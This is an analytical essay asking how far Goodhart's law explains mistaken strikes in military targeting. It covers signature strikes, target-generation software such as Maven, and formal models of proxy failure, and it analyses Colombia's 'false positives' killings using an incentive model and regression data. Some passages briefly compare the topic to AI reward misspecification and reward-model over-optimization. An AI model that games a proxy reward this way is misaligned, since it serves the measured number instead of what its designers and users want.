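# Limits of the Goodhart Analogy for Military Targeting

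## How armies choose targets and what Goodhart's law says

Military targeting is how armed forces decide which people, vehicles and buildings to attack. The law of war permits attacks on fighters and military objects and forbids attacks on civilians, but the officers and analysts who choose targets can seldom see directly whether a target is military or civilian. They rely on signs such as a man's movements over several days, the numbers his phone calls, an entry in a database of enemy facilities, or a score from a computer program. When these signs are misleading and civilians die, one common explanation is Goodhart's law. The law began as a 1975 remark about monetary policy, and its popular form is that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure. AI researchers cite the same law when a system earns a high score in training but does something its designers did not want.

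A sign of this kind is a proxy, an observable feature or score that people use in place of something they cannot observe directly. In an interview with the University of Bonn (2023), a researcher gave test scores as an everyday example. Schools use them to measure knowledge, but teachers may find ways to raise them without students learning more. The true goal is what the proxy should track. In targeting, that goal is to strike lawful military targets and spare everyone else. A mistaken target is a civilian or civilian site that the process wrongly selects as military. Proxy drift is a growing gap between what the proxy selects and the true goal, whatever the cause.

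Drift differs from plain inaccuracy. Marc Garlasco, who ran the Pentagon's search for high-value targets when American forces invaded Iraq in 2003, recommended fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders. According to *Kill Chain*, a 2026 essay on the history of American targeting, the bombs were precise, but none of the fifty strikes killed its intended target. These failures did not require drift, because the intelligence was already poor when the planners received it.

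### The steps from detection to strike

American forces divide an attack on a target that turns up at short notice into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They detect something, establish where it is, keep it in view, choose a weapon and obtain approval, fire, and estimate the damage. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, from a commercial series of military handbooks, uses the sequence's colloquial name, the "kill chain". The official American manual on joint targeting, *JP 3-60* (2018), covers these steps under dynamic targeting.

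Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an online explainer from a group that monitors civilian harm, illustrates these proxies through an invented man called Christo. An algorithm scanning satellite images flags unmarked trucks at a disused community centre, and the army then tracks every phone that enters the area. One phone sends a text message whose machine translation contains the words "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is away. Telecoms records match the phone to Christo, who is 30. A scoring system rates residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy army. Christo has a seven, the lowest score at which the system classifies someone as a member.

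The analyst has three minutes to check the evidence behind the number. About 20% of Christo's Instagram followers and 30% of his Facebook connections are in the enemy army. He has called its members six times in two weeks, and cameras have recorded him near one of its bases three times. The analyst skips the rest and confirms the rating. A drone arrives over the community centre, where recognition software labels four figures as military-aged males from their size and gait.

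Nobody in this story observes that Christo is a soldier. The phone is a proxy for its owner, the registration record is a proxy for whoever now carries the phone, and friendship is a proxy for allegiance. One error can also lead to others. If Christo had sold the phone, the system would have scored the wrong man, and every later check would have examined that man's friends.

The case is fiction, but real armies and agencies use the same kinds of signs. SKYNET, a program of the US National Security Agency, searched phone records for al-Qaeda couriers and treated habits such as swapping SIM cards in one handset as signs of covert activity. In the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the proxy was a database entry. *Kill Chain* recounts that the entry still classed the building as military years after it had become a school.

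Assessment, the last step, also depends on proxies. In the late 1960s, under a programme called Igloo White, the United States scattered some twenty thousand acoustic and seismic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route into South Vietnam. Computers in Thailand used the signals to predict convoy positions, which aircraft then bombed. The sensors could not distinguish a truck from an ox cart. The North Vietnamese worked this out and played recordings of truck engines, herded animals past the sensors and hung buckets of urine in trees to set off the chemical detectors. The Air Force claimed forty-six thousand trucks destroyed or damaged over the campaign, but the CIA reported that the claims for one year exceeded the number of trucks thought to exist in all of North Vietnam. The sensor signals failed as a proxy because the enemy faked them, while the truck counts failed because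 the Air Force was assessing its own performance.

### Signature strikes and target-generation systems

A signature strike targets unidentified people because their behaviour fits a pattern. Global-e's *What's Wrong with "Signature Strikes"?* contrasts it with a targeted killing, in which the attacker has verified who the target is. Before a signature strike, observers may watch for several days and see, for example, people carrying weapons at a place that terrorists frequent. Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* dates the American practice in Pakistan to early 2008, when operators gained permission to strike convoys without confirming who was inside, if the convoys looked like those of Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run.

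The method is older than drones. Zenko quotes a passage about Vietnam from Colin Powell's memoir, in which a helicopter pilot who saw a suspicious-looking peasant would fire in front of him. If the man moved, the crew took the movement as evidence of hostile intent and fired at him. A frightened farmer would move too, so the test could hardly distinguish farmers from fighters.

Signatures vary widely in quality. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collected the examples that officials, most of them anonymous, had given to reporters. One was a compound where unknown people were assembling a car bomb. At the other extreme, Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, gave the definition as "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller examined 14 types of signature. According to a summary quoted by CNAS (2013), a Washington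 think tank, he accepted strikes on unknown people transporting weapons and on known al-Qaeda compounds as legally justified. In an abstract reproduced in the blog post *Targeted killings and signature strikes* (2012), Heller said that the vast majority of US drone attacks were signature strikes.

A target-generation system is software that scores or lists people or places as possible targets. The best-documented current example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. Maven merges radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and intercepted communications into one picture. With three clicks, a user can turn a point on the map into a formal detection, which then moves through columns on a screen, one for each stage of the decision. The software ranks combinations of weapon and platform, and an officer picks one. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare,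 2026) adds that commanders can generate lists of targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Such software was in heavy use by 2026. Senior US officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in the war on Iran. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, but that figure includes every target the US military hit, whether or not software identified it. Airwars lists Iran, Ukraine and Gaza as places where militaries use the kinds of AI its story describes. In exercises that *Kill Chain* describes, twenty soldiers with Maven handled a volume of targeting work that took about two thousand people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

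Sources disagree about which part of the software generates the targets. Klare says Maven makes the lists together with Claude, a language model from Anthropic that became part of the system in late 2024. *Kill Chain*, which draws on product demonstrations and training material, reports that the language model plays a minor role, summarizing documents and answering queries, while older computer-vision and sensor-fusion programs detect the targets. In both accounts, the output is a proxy that a human officer is supposed to check.

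### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate that had shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In an encyclopedia entry reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart concedes that the oil shock and other disturbances would have caused some decline anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets. The oil shock hit the other aggregates too, so it does not easily explain this difference.

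At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart stated as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He later called this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. His entry gives two mechanisms. First, people under control change their behaviour to meet the target. This is also the core of the Lucas critique, a better-developed argument in economics about why policies upset the patterns they rely on. Second, the authorities want to show success, and may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation to claim it.

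Goodhart's law applies to relationships that were once real. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law is about significant regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected, and that spurious correlations are a separate problem. A signature that never distinguished militants from farmers is a bad proxy, but its failure is not an instance of Goodhart's law.

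The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her *'Improving ratings'* (1997) was about the auditing of British universities. Her wording is broader than Goodhart's because it doesn't mention a statistical regularity, and less cautious because it omits the word "tend".

In a 1976 paper, reprinted in 2011, the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed what he called two pessimistic laws: the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more reason people have to falsify it, and the more its use will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. His examples include school tests, body counts in Vietnam, and police departments whose superiors judged them by their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence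 by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. This made the clearance rate worthless as a statistic and also made the sentencing of burglars worse. Goodhart's formulation leaves out this second kind of damage, which is to the process itself. In military terms, a pattern used to pick out fighters would become less reliable under Goodhart's law, while under Campbell's, soldiers would change what they do, and to whom, to improve a number.

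In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) remark that wide use may have left the term "Goodhart's law" ambiguous, and they separate it into four variants. Military targeting adds another ambiguity, because Strathern uses "target" to mean a level of performance that somebody has to reach, while armies use it to mean someone or something to attack. A phone pattern that analysts use to choose whom to attack becomes a target in Strathern's sense only if somebody gains by producing more matches.

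### How defence analysts use the law

Defence analysts have mostly applied Goodhart's law to the way armed forces grade themselves. *Goodhart's Law* (Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues, 2022), a report for the American defence research organization CNA, distinguishes measures of effectiveness, which capture the result a commander wants, from measures of performance, which merely correlate with it. Measures of effectiveness are hard to manipulate but also hard to obtain, so analysts often settle for measures of performance. The report gives fighter aircraft readiness rates as one example. Its remedies include taking data from outside the organization being evaluated, changing the measures at random over time, and having a team try to cheat a measure before anyone adopts it.

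Joseph Hoecherl, a US Air Force major, describes such a case in *The Evil Genie* (2022). One Air Force readiness rating divides the number of personnel in a unit by the number of posts it may fill, so the fastest way to improve the rating is to abolish posts. Hoecherl watched a group with orders to raise readiness recommend blocking any future growth in posts at the units concerned. This would have improved the ratio but reduced actual readiness. He adds that, over time, officers who do well on a flawed measure are promoted, and they are the least likely to question it later. Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues extend the law to measuring a force's capacity to kill in *The lethality paradox* (2025). Personnel may train to the standard instead of acquiring the skill behind it, and measuring can itself create operational vulnerabilities.

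These analysts have a firm basis for using the law, because in each case somebody benefits from a better number. The law is harder to apply to the proxies used to select people for attack. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) is the closest formal treatment. It covers people who know how a model scores them and alter their own data. If the model predicts an outcome by adding up traits, each with a weight β, a person who shifts a trait by *a* gains β*a* and loses *ca*²/2. The person stops at *a* = β/*c*, where any further shift would lose more than it gains. An uncorrected prediction is then too high by β²/*c*, summed over all the traits. The error is largest where the model puts a large weight on a trait that is easy to fake.

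Unlike a loan applicant, a fighter wants a low score, and most civilians do not know that anyone is scoring them. The model therefore implies that fighters will slip below the cut-off. Mistaken targets would then make up a larger share of the list because fighters had left it, but no additional civilians would be on it. The number of civilians would rise only if something else changed. For example, an enemy might plant decoys, as on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, or a commander might keep the list full by lowering the strike threshold, the level of confidence at which the rules allow an attack.

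### The comparison with AI training

The designers of an AI system often cannot write down exactly what they want from it, so they train it on a reward, a number that stands in for what they want. For language models, that number often comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human judgments. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward and what the designers want. Hoecherl, who explicitly links this problem to military metrics, gives the example of social media algorithms that show people incendiary posts because those posts bring the most traffic. Optimizing for traffic produces this result without any intention to make people angry. In both AI training and military targeting, people cannot observe the true goal directly, so they act on a proxy and may discover the mismatch only after it has caused damage.

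Training, however, includes a step that actively searches for whatever scores highest. The strength of that search is called optimization pressure, and Goodhart's law can explain why a targeting proxy drifts only if something similar acts in the kill chain. A soldier whose career depends on reported kills might supply that pressure. A president who relaxes the rules for striking does not obviously supply it, and neither does an office that leaves a database entry uncorrected for a decade, but both can widen the gap between the people an army hits and the people it may lawfully hit.

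## How to tell optimization pressure from other causes of drift

If a target list contains more civilians every month, the cause could be soldiers optimizing for a number, a looser targeting rule or records that nobody updates. These causes leave different evidence and call for different remedies. Optimization pressure is the hardest to recognize because it can damage a proxy in several ways and sometimes doesn't damage it at all.

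### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant call their four variants regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional variant occurs, for example, when a program ranks phone users by how closely they resemble known couriers. Each score combines a person's real connection to couriers, if any, with error from things like a borrowed phone or an unusual week of travel. People at the top of the ranking tend to have both a real connection and a large error that raises their score, so their scores overstate the connection. Any imperfect measure has this effect, which is why they consider it the most fundamental of the four.

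Extremal Goodhart occurs when the highest scores lie outside the range in which analysts learned how the score relates to what it is meant to predict. A man who calls enemy fighters six times in two weeks may well be one of them, but a man who calls them sixty times may be a journalist or a go-between who arranges prisoner exchanges. The rule that more calls make someone more likely to be a fighter could be sound for most residents but wrong for the few people it ranks highest.

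In the causal variant, the party using the proxy breaks the relationship by its own actions. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who puts so many windmills in a windy area that they change the wind. An army could do the same to a phone signature. If it destroys the shops and phone masts in a district, residents will start sharing handsets and swapping SIM cards, and these habits will no longer distinguish couriers from anyone else.

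Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims, such as the North Vietnamese who played truck noises to American sensors. Manheim and Garrabrant also include "cobra effects", named after a possibly untrue story that the British in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In these cases the authority itself creates the motive by paying for the proxy. An army that rewards reported kills risks doing the same.

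In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2024), an article on failing proxies in biology, economics and AI, John, Caldwell and colleagues sort the four variants of Goodhart's law into two groups. Regressional and extremal Goodhart are problems of inference, because selection picks cases from a part of the data where the proxy is less reliable but changes nothing in the world. Causal and adversarial Goodhart are problems of control, because someone's action changes the proxy, the goal or the link between them.

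Regressional and extremal errors make a target list inaccurate, but they don't make it less accurate over time if the population and the cut-off stay the same. They produce drift only if selection becomes stricter, for instance because the army scores a larger population and keeps the list the same length. Causal and adversarial effects can make a proxy worse even at a fixed cut-off.

### When stricter selection helps and when it hurts

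A simple calculation shows that a growing gap between a proxy and its goal need not be harmful. In this calculation, the proxy is the sum of the goal and an independent error, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In targeting, the goal could be how deeply a person is involved in the fighting.

Selecting the top 10% on the proxy gives a mean proxy of about 2.48 and a mean goal of 1.24. Selecting the top 1% gives 3.77 and 1.88. Goal and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of a high score. The mean goal rises with stricter selection, even though the tighter cutoff also produces what look like signs of a failing proxy. The mean gap between proxy and goal grows from 1.24 to 1.88, and their correlation falls from 0.71 in the whole population to 0.38 within the top 10% and 0.30 within the top 1%. If everyone below the population's average goal is a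 civilian, civilians make up 5% of the people selected at the 10% cutoff and 0.5% of those selected at the 1% cutoff.

In the same example, an army that relaxes its standard puts more civilians on its target list. In a population of one million, the top 1% contains 10,000 people, of whom 50 are civilians. The top 10% contains 100,000 people, of whom 5,000 are civilians. The looser rule multiplies the mistaken targets by a hundred, although nobody has gamed the proxy and it is as informative as before. Under these assumptions, selecting more strictly on the score protects civilians. Real populations contain a much larger share of civilians than this example, which makes both lists worse, but the looser list still contains more civilians.

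The result depends on the normal distribution. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also model the measure as the goal plus an error, but they vary the error's distribution. They prove that the outcome depends on the distribution's tail, meaning how often very large errors occur.

In the simplest case, the goal has only two values, 1 for a fighter and 0 for a civilian. To reach a cut-off *m*, a fighter needs an error of at least *m* − 1, while a civilian needs an error of at least *m*. The mix of fighters and civilians on the list depends on how much more likely the smaller error is.

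- With normal errors, this ratio keeps growing as the cut-off rises, so a stricter list contains a smaller share of civilians.
- With exponential errors, which have a somewhat thicker tail, the ratio is constant beyond a certain point. A stricter list is then shorter but no more accurate.
- With power-law errors, where very large errors are fairly common, the ratio shrinks towards one. If the chance of an error above *x* falls as 1/*x*^2.5, a fighter is 5.7 times as likely as a civilian to pass a cut-off of 2, but only 1.3 times as likely to pass a cut-off of 10.

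El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same pattern for a goal that varies evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the mean goal rises and then levels off, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. With power-law errors, it rises, then drops sharply and ends near the average of the unselected population, which they call a strong Goodhart's law. The over-optimization of reward models in AI training can follow a similar curve. If the error is independent of the goal, though, the list never becomes worse than a random draw, because a fighter always needs a smaller upward error than a civilian to reach the cut-off.

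For thick-tailed errors, they give a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. A list that names a few thousand people out of several million is far more selective than that. If the goal also has a thick tail, the harm may begin only at much greater selectivity, about one in four million in one of their examples, and it disappears if the goal's tail is thicker than the error's. But thick-tailed goals don't fit targeting well, because a person either is a lawful target or is not.

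Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and error are independent. Let *a* be the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. If both are normal and the goal varies more than the error, the mean goal above a high cut-off *m* is roughly *m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*). As *m* rises, the goal therefore keeps improving, although its correlation with the proxy fades to zero. They call this case benign. When *a* = *b* and *c* = 0, the formula gives the same ratio of one half as the calculation above.

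In the second and much worse case, the error is thick-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. Selecting on the proxy then drives the goal to its minimum, which is worse than choosing at random. A lighter tail makes this happen faster, so tail thickness is not all that matters. In targeting, this could happen if the people least involved in the fighting produced the most suspicious data. An ambulance driver who visits every strike site and takes calls from all sides might be one example.

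Feedback can make matters worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever it shows. The measure underestimated this shift, but its correlation with the true goal was 0.8 across the candidate settings. Out of 100,000 settings, the one that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best setting for the goal scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not offer this toy model as compelling evidence about real systems. The model is relevant to targeting because strikes also change how people move and whom they call, which changes the data used to produce the next target list.

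Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that in real settings nobody has direct access to either the goal or the error. An army could still investigate a sample of its selected targets at several score levels. If accuracy falls as the score rises, stricter selection is making targeting worse. If accuracy rises with the score, any drift probably has another cause.

A proxy can also do damage by drawing effort away from whatever it leaves out. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* studies a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which value depends on many features, the proxy counts only some of them, and resources are limited. Maximizing the proxy eventually pushes every uncounted feature to its lowest possible level, because resources spent on it could go to a counted feature instead. If a targeting team has a fixed number of analyst hours and its superiors count approved targets, time spent checking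 whether a barracks is still a barracks leaves less time to find new targets, so checking gradually shrinks to whatever minimum the rules enforce.

Neth shows that this leaves things worse than they were at the start if some uncounted feature is so important that no gain elsewhere makes up for losing it. Protection of civilians is plausibly such a feature. The proof covers only the long run, though, and does not establish how quickly things would get worse.

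### Broad and narrow readings

These results all assume that something selects or rewards high scores. Writers disagree about whether Goodhart's law should also cover proxies that fail for other reasons.

John and colleagues argue for a wide scope. Their opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials fighting the plague paid a bounty for rats and later for rat tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but live rats without tails began to appear in the streets, and some people bred rats for the money. The article treats this as the same phenomenon as drug addiction, misleading mating displays in animals and the American body count in Vietnam. Nobody needs to cheat on purpose, because in a large enough population selection alone will favor whatever produces the proxy with the least effort.

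The article does require that feedback based on the proxy have consequences for the people or things it measures, and that there be ways to raise the proxy without serving the goal. Several of the commentaries published with it applied the idea more loosely. Jakob Kapeller and three co-authors objected that many proxies fail without any feedback loop. They cited the profits of scientific publishers, which run at 20 to 40% partly because researchers write and review articles without pay. Profit would be a poor measure of how well these firms perform even if nobody were trying to increase it.

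In their reply, John and colleagues accept the point and distinguish "closed" failure, in which optimization makes the proxy worse, from "open" failure, in which the proxy is poor for reasons outside the optimization. Both count as proxy failure on the broad reading. On the narrow reading, Goodhart's law covers only closed failure, so a case counts only if something selected or rewarded high scores.

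The broad reading does not depend on motives, which are hard to prove in any army and harder in a secret programme. It also draws attention to less visible forms of selection, such as the promotions that Hoecherl described, which can entrench a flawed measure even if no officer ever manipulated a number. But if open failure counts, almost any mistaken strike becomes an example of Goodhart's law, and the law can no longer help to distinguish one cause from another.

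It also cannot help in choosing a remedy. John and colleagues warn that open and closed failure can call for opposite responses, since relying more on a proxy may help with open failure but tends to make closed failure worse. If a list of protected hospitals fails because only half the commands consult it, the remedy is for every command to consult it. If a kill count fails because soldiers inflate it to win promotion, giving it more weight will produce more inflation. The reply itself leaves out several proposed extensions, such as people who deliberately misunderstand instructions, on the ground that too wide a scope reduces precision.

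The narrow reading is better suited to diagnosis because its predictions can turn out wrong, but it leaves out a good deal. John and colleagues note that even random change in a complex environment will tend to separate a proxy from its goal. For example, a building's use can change while its database entry stays the same. Neth's preferred remedy is to stop optimizing once things get worse, but he adds that people may continue for legal or institutional reasons, which his framework doesn't cover. In an army, such reasons could be most of the explanation.

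### Five causes and what each predicts

The table sets out five candidate causes of drift. Only selection on a score and personal rewards involve optimization pressure.

| Cause | What must be present | Pattern it predicts | Remedy that should work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on a score | A score that ranks people or places, and a process that takes the highest | Errors concentrate among the highest scores; beyond some point, a stricter cut-off no longer improves the list or makes it worse | Select less strictly; check the top scores against independent evidence; combine or replace scores |
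| Personal rewards | Pay, leave or promotion that depends on a number, and a way to raise the number without serving the true goal | Results jump when the reward begins, bunch around the quota and exceed outside counts; people invent cases | End the reward, or have outsiders verify the number |
| Loosened rules | A decision that lowers the strike threshold | Mistaken targets rise soon after the decision wherever it applies; accuracy at any given score stays the same | Restore the threshold |
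| Many hands (so many people contribute that none is clearly answerable) | Several offices that each handle part of the decision, and nobody responsible for the whole | Errors arise at handovers, persist for years and benefit nobody; somebody often had the correct information | Make one person answerable for each record, with the power to stop a strike |
| One-way accountability | Penalties for missing a real target, and few or none for striking a mistaken one | People resolve doubtful cases by striking; missed targets lead to inquiries and dead civilians seldom do | Investigate and penalize both kinds of error |

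The signs of personal rewards are the best documented, mostly outside the military. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) draws on a study of English hospitals in the 2000s, when the government set strict targets for emergency waiting times. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances, cancelled operations to move staff to the emergency room, or put stretchers in hallways and classed them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey only 69% said they were. The study also describes older habits in Soviet factories, where results clustered around the target and a prudent director exceeded the plan by 5% but never by 25%.

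A gap between official and outside figures is weak evidence of optimization pressure by itself, because it would also appear under one-way accountability. An army that faces no penalty for dead civilians has little reason to look for them. A better test is whether people produce targets where there were none. A soldier with a quota may gain by luring a farmer to a remote place and killing him. A soldier who merely fears blame for letting a fighter escape gains nothing by doing this, although he will shoot in doubtful cases.

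Loosened rules and one-way accountability are also easy to confuse, since both lower the confidence people require before they strike. Timing helps to separate them. A signed, dated order changes the rules, and its effects should appear across all the units under it and reverse when a later order tightens the rules. One-way accountability needs no order, and its effects may continue after a leader tightens the written rules if nobody enforces them.

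The problem of many hands is the most likely explanation when an error benefits nobody and does not grow with anyone's effort. Investigators should still check for rewards further back in the process. A clerk may gain nothing by failing to update a record, but his office may have moved staff from maintaining old entries to producing new ones because its superiors count only the new ones. That would be the diversion of effort that Neth's model describes, and assigning an owner to each record would achieve little until the superiors changed what they count.

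Several causes can act at once, and fixing one removes only the harm it caused. If a unit has both a kill quota and a loose strike threshold, ending the quota should stop the unit from inventing kills but not from mistakenly striking people who look suspicious. The period after a reform therefore reveals more about the causes than the period of failure does, provided the army changed one thing at a time and someone outside the unit counted the dead.

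## Rewards for kills in Colombia, Vietnam and Ukraine

Between 2002 and 2008, Colombian soldiers murdered thousands of civilians and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these killings false positives, but the soldiers usually knew that their victims were not guerrillas. These murders are the clearest military example of people inventing cases to raise a number that brought them rewards. American officers in Vietnam also competed over enemy body counts, and Ukraine now gives drone units points for confirmed strikes. Comparing the three cases helps to show how much of the damage comes from the reward and how much from nobody checking the number.

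### What the Colombian army rewarded

Álvaro Uribe won Colombia's presidency in 2002 after a campaign dominated by the war with two guerrilla groups, the FARC and the ELN. The army grew from about 160,000 soldiers that year to roughly 430,000 by the end of the decade, and his government also gave soldiers stronger incentives to kill guerrillas. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) dates these incentives from the start of 2003 to the end of 2008.

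Many of the rewards were informal. Soldiers who reported combat kills could receive leave, medals, training courses or promotion. One soldier told Philip Alston, a UN investigator, that soldiers got 15 days of leave for a killing and tried to "earn" time off before important holidays. A sergeant involved in the murders won a trip to the United States for a course on human rights, and went back to killing when he returned.

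Directive 29, a secret defence ministry order of 17 November 2005, added cash payments for killing or capturing members of illegal armed groups, seizing weapons and passing on information. In principle the money was for civilian informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some soldiers received it. The directive allowed at most 15 rewards for top leaders but any number for lower ranks, so a payment was always available for killing an unknown young man who could be passed off as a low-ranking member. No superior had to authorize the operation beforehand, and intelligence produced after a death could justify it.

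Soldiers abducted victims or lured them to remote places, killed them and put weapons on the bodies. They often chose people on the margins of society, such as the homeless, the mentally ill and petty criminals. Soldiers had kept some of the weapons from earlier operations for this purpose, without recording them. The staging was sometimes careless. One victim had his boots on the wrong feet, and another had a gun's magazine inside his boot.

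Promotion mattered most to colonels. The army was creating brigades faster than it could produce generals to command them, so it put colonels in charge of some. The step from colonel to general is the hardest in a Colombian officer's career, and a colonel's chances depended on his brigade's results. One captain testified that a colonel he had known wanted only to collect enough "statistics" to become a general. In Brigade XI, officers who missed the quota for kills had to leave. Colonel Borja, who confessed to 57 false positives, said that his commander there, Colonel Peña, set killing goals and wanted to top the ranking of brigades.

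### How the incentive model works

Acemoglu and colleagues adapt a standard economic model of an employee who has several tasks. An officer chooses how much effort to put into fighting guerrillas, *a*ₜ, and how much into faking kills, *a*f. His true and false kills, both on a logarithmic scale, are:

- true kills = *a*ₜ + chance
- false kills = χ × true kills + *a*f + chance

The term with χ covers civilians who die by accident in real fighting. Superiors cannot fully separate the two kinds of kill, so they reward

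- measured performance = true kills + α × false kills

where α lies between 0 and 1 and describes how easily a false kill passes for a real one. If local courts investigate every death competently, α is close to 0. If they are corrupt or ineffective, it is close to 1.

The officer receives a fixed salary plus π*s* times his measured performance, where *s* is the strength of the incentive scheme and π is how much he cares about his record. A colonel hoping for promotion has a higher π. Effort reduces the officer's payoff by ½(*c*ₜ*a*ₜ² + *c*f*a*f²) + δ*a*ₜ*a*f. A positive δ means that each kind of effort makes the other harder, for instance because a patrol cannot pursue guerrillas while it is staging a body.

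He adds effort of each kind until one more unit costs as much as it earns. Without accidental deaths (χ = 0), this gives two conditions:

- *c*ₜ*a*ₜ + δ*a*f = π*s*
- *c*f*a*f + δ*a*ₜ = απ*s*

When he does some of both, the solution is:

- *a*f = π*s*(α*c*ₜ − δ) / (*c*ₜ*c*f − δ²)
- *a*ₜ = π*s*(*c*f − αδ) / (*c*ₜ*c*f − δ²)

For example, suppose both cost terms and π*s* equal 1, and δ is 0.5. If α is 0.5, the officer puts 1 unit of effort into fighting and none into faking. If α is 1, he puts 0.67 into each, so his real effort falls by a third while his measured performance rises from 1 to 1.33.

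In this model, rewards and impunity multiply each other's effect on faking. In the simplest case, where δ is also 0, faking equals απ*s*/*c*f, so it is zero if either the reward or the chance of getting away with it is zero. If δ is positive, the officer fakes nothing as long as α is at or below δ/*c*ₜ, however large the reward. The model does not include prison as a separate deterrent, and courts reduce faking only by making fakes harder to pass off.

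The model predicts that stronger incentives increase both true and false kills, and do so more under colonels. Its predictions also help distinguish murder from accident. If civilians were dying only by accident, true kills should rise more where courts are weak, because accidental deaths would count as successes too and make real fighting more rewarding. If officers are murdering civilians to fake kills, false kills should rise more where courts are weak, but true kills need not.

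A further result is that an officer who profits from fakes usually gains when α rises, which gives him a reason to obstruct the judges. Campbell's law describes this damage to the surrounding process, which Goodhart's law leaves out.

### What the data show

Acemoglu and colleagues took their counts of false positives from CINEP, a Jesuit organization that collects press reports and accounts from local clergy. They measured real combat with a related dataset on killings of guerrillas and paramilitaries by government forces. The averages below are per municipality and year.

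| | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive events | 0.010 | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| Civilians killed in them | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Real combat events with rebel deaths | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.058 |
| Rebels killed in them | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |

Under the incentives, false-positive events became thirteen times as frequent, while real combat events rose by only 7%. The number of rebels killed fell, although the earlier average includes a single bombardment in September 2002 that killed 260 guerrillas. If the civilian deaths had been accidents caused by heavier fighting, they should have risen roughly in proportion to real combat.

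The decline in false positives after 2008 is harder to interpret because real combat also collapsed. There were about 2 false-positive events per hundred real combat events before the incentives, 30 during them and 12 afterwards. False positives therefore fell faster than real combat, but they remained more common relative to it than before 2003.

Much else changed in Colombia in those years, so national averages cannot show whether incentives caused the rise. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 893 municipalities to see whether false positives rose more where colonels led a larger share of the brigades and where courts were weaker. They measured court weakness by the share of complaints against public officials in 1995–1999 that concerned judicial staff. Their regressions control for permanent differences between municipalities and for changes common to the whole country.

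Weak courts were associated with an extra rise of 0.159 in faked events (standard error 0.039), and colonels with an extra rise of 0.032 (standard error 0.016), measured as the logarithm of one plus the number of events. Real combat events also rose somewhat more under colonels (0.043, standard error 0.024), but not where courts were weak (−0.061, standard error 0.088). This is the pattern the model predicts for deliberate faking.

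The effects of commanders' rank and court quality are small compared with the thirteenfold rise. Replacing every colonel with a general would have reduced false-positive events by about 7%, and raising every court to the best level would have reduced them by about 10%. Most of the increase happened everywhere at once, so that part has no comparison group. Acemoglu and colleagues state that their estimates "do not correspond to causal effects", because other changes over time could explain the patterns.

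The colonel result is also less robust than the court result. It loses statistical significance without the control variables, and when each municipality has its own time trend, it holds only if the incentives are assumed to have strengthened gradually. If career pressure and impunity amplify each other, places with both many colonels and weak courts should show an additional rise. They showed no clear additional rise, though that estimate is imprecise.

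The incentives do not seem to have improved security. Guerrilla and paramilitary attacks did not decline more in colonel-led areas, and government attacks on armed groups fell there. Complaints about judges also became a larger share of all complaints in these areas, which would fit officers weakening the courts. In the basic estimates, colonel-led areas already differed in 2002, before the incentives began. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this difference to outliers, and the later rise remains when they remove the outliers, but they are still a little cautious about the result.

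### What the peace tribunal found

Colombia's 2016 peace agreement with the FARC created a tribunal, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP), whose trials have revealed much more about how the killings worked. In September 2025 it sentenced 12 former members of the La Popa battalion for 135 murders in and around Valledupar between 2002 and 2005 (Colombia Reports, *War crimes tribunal sentences soldiers to 8 years of restorative labor*, 2025). Because they had admitted their guilt, the 12 received restorative work and restrictions on their liberty instead of prison.

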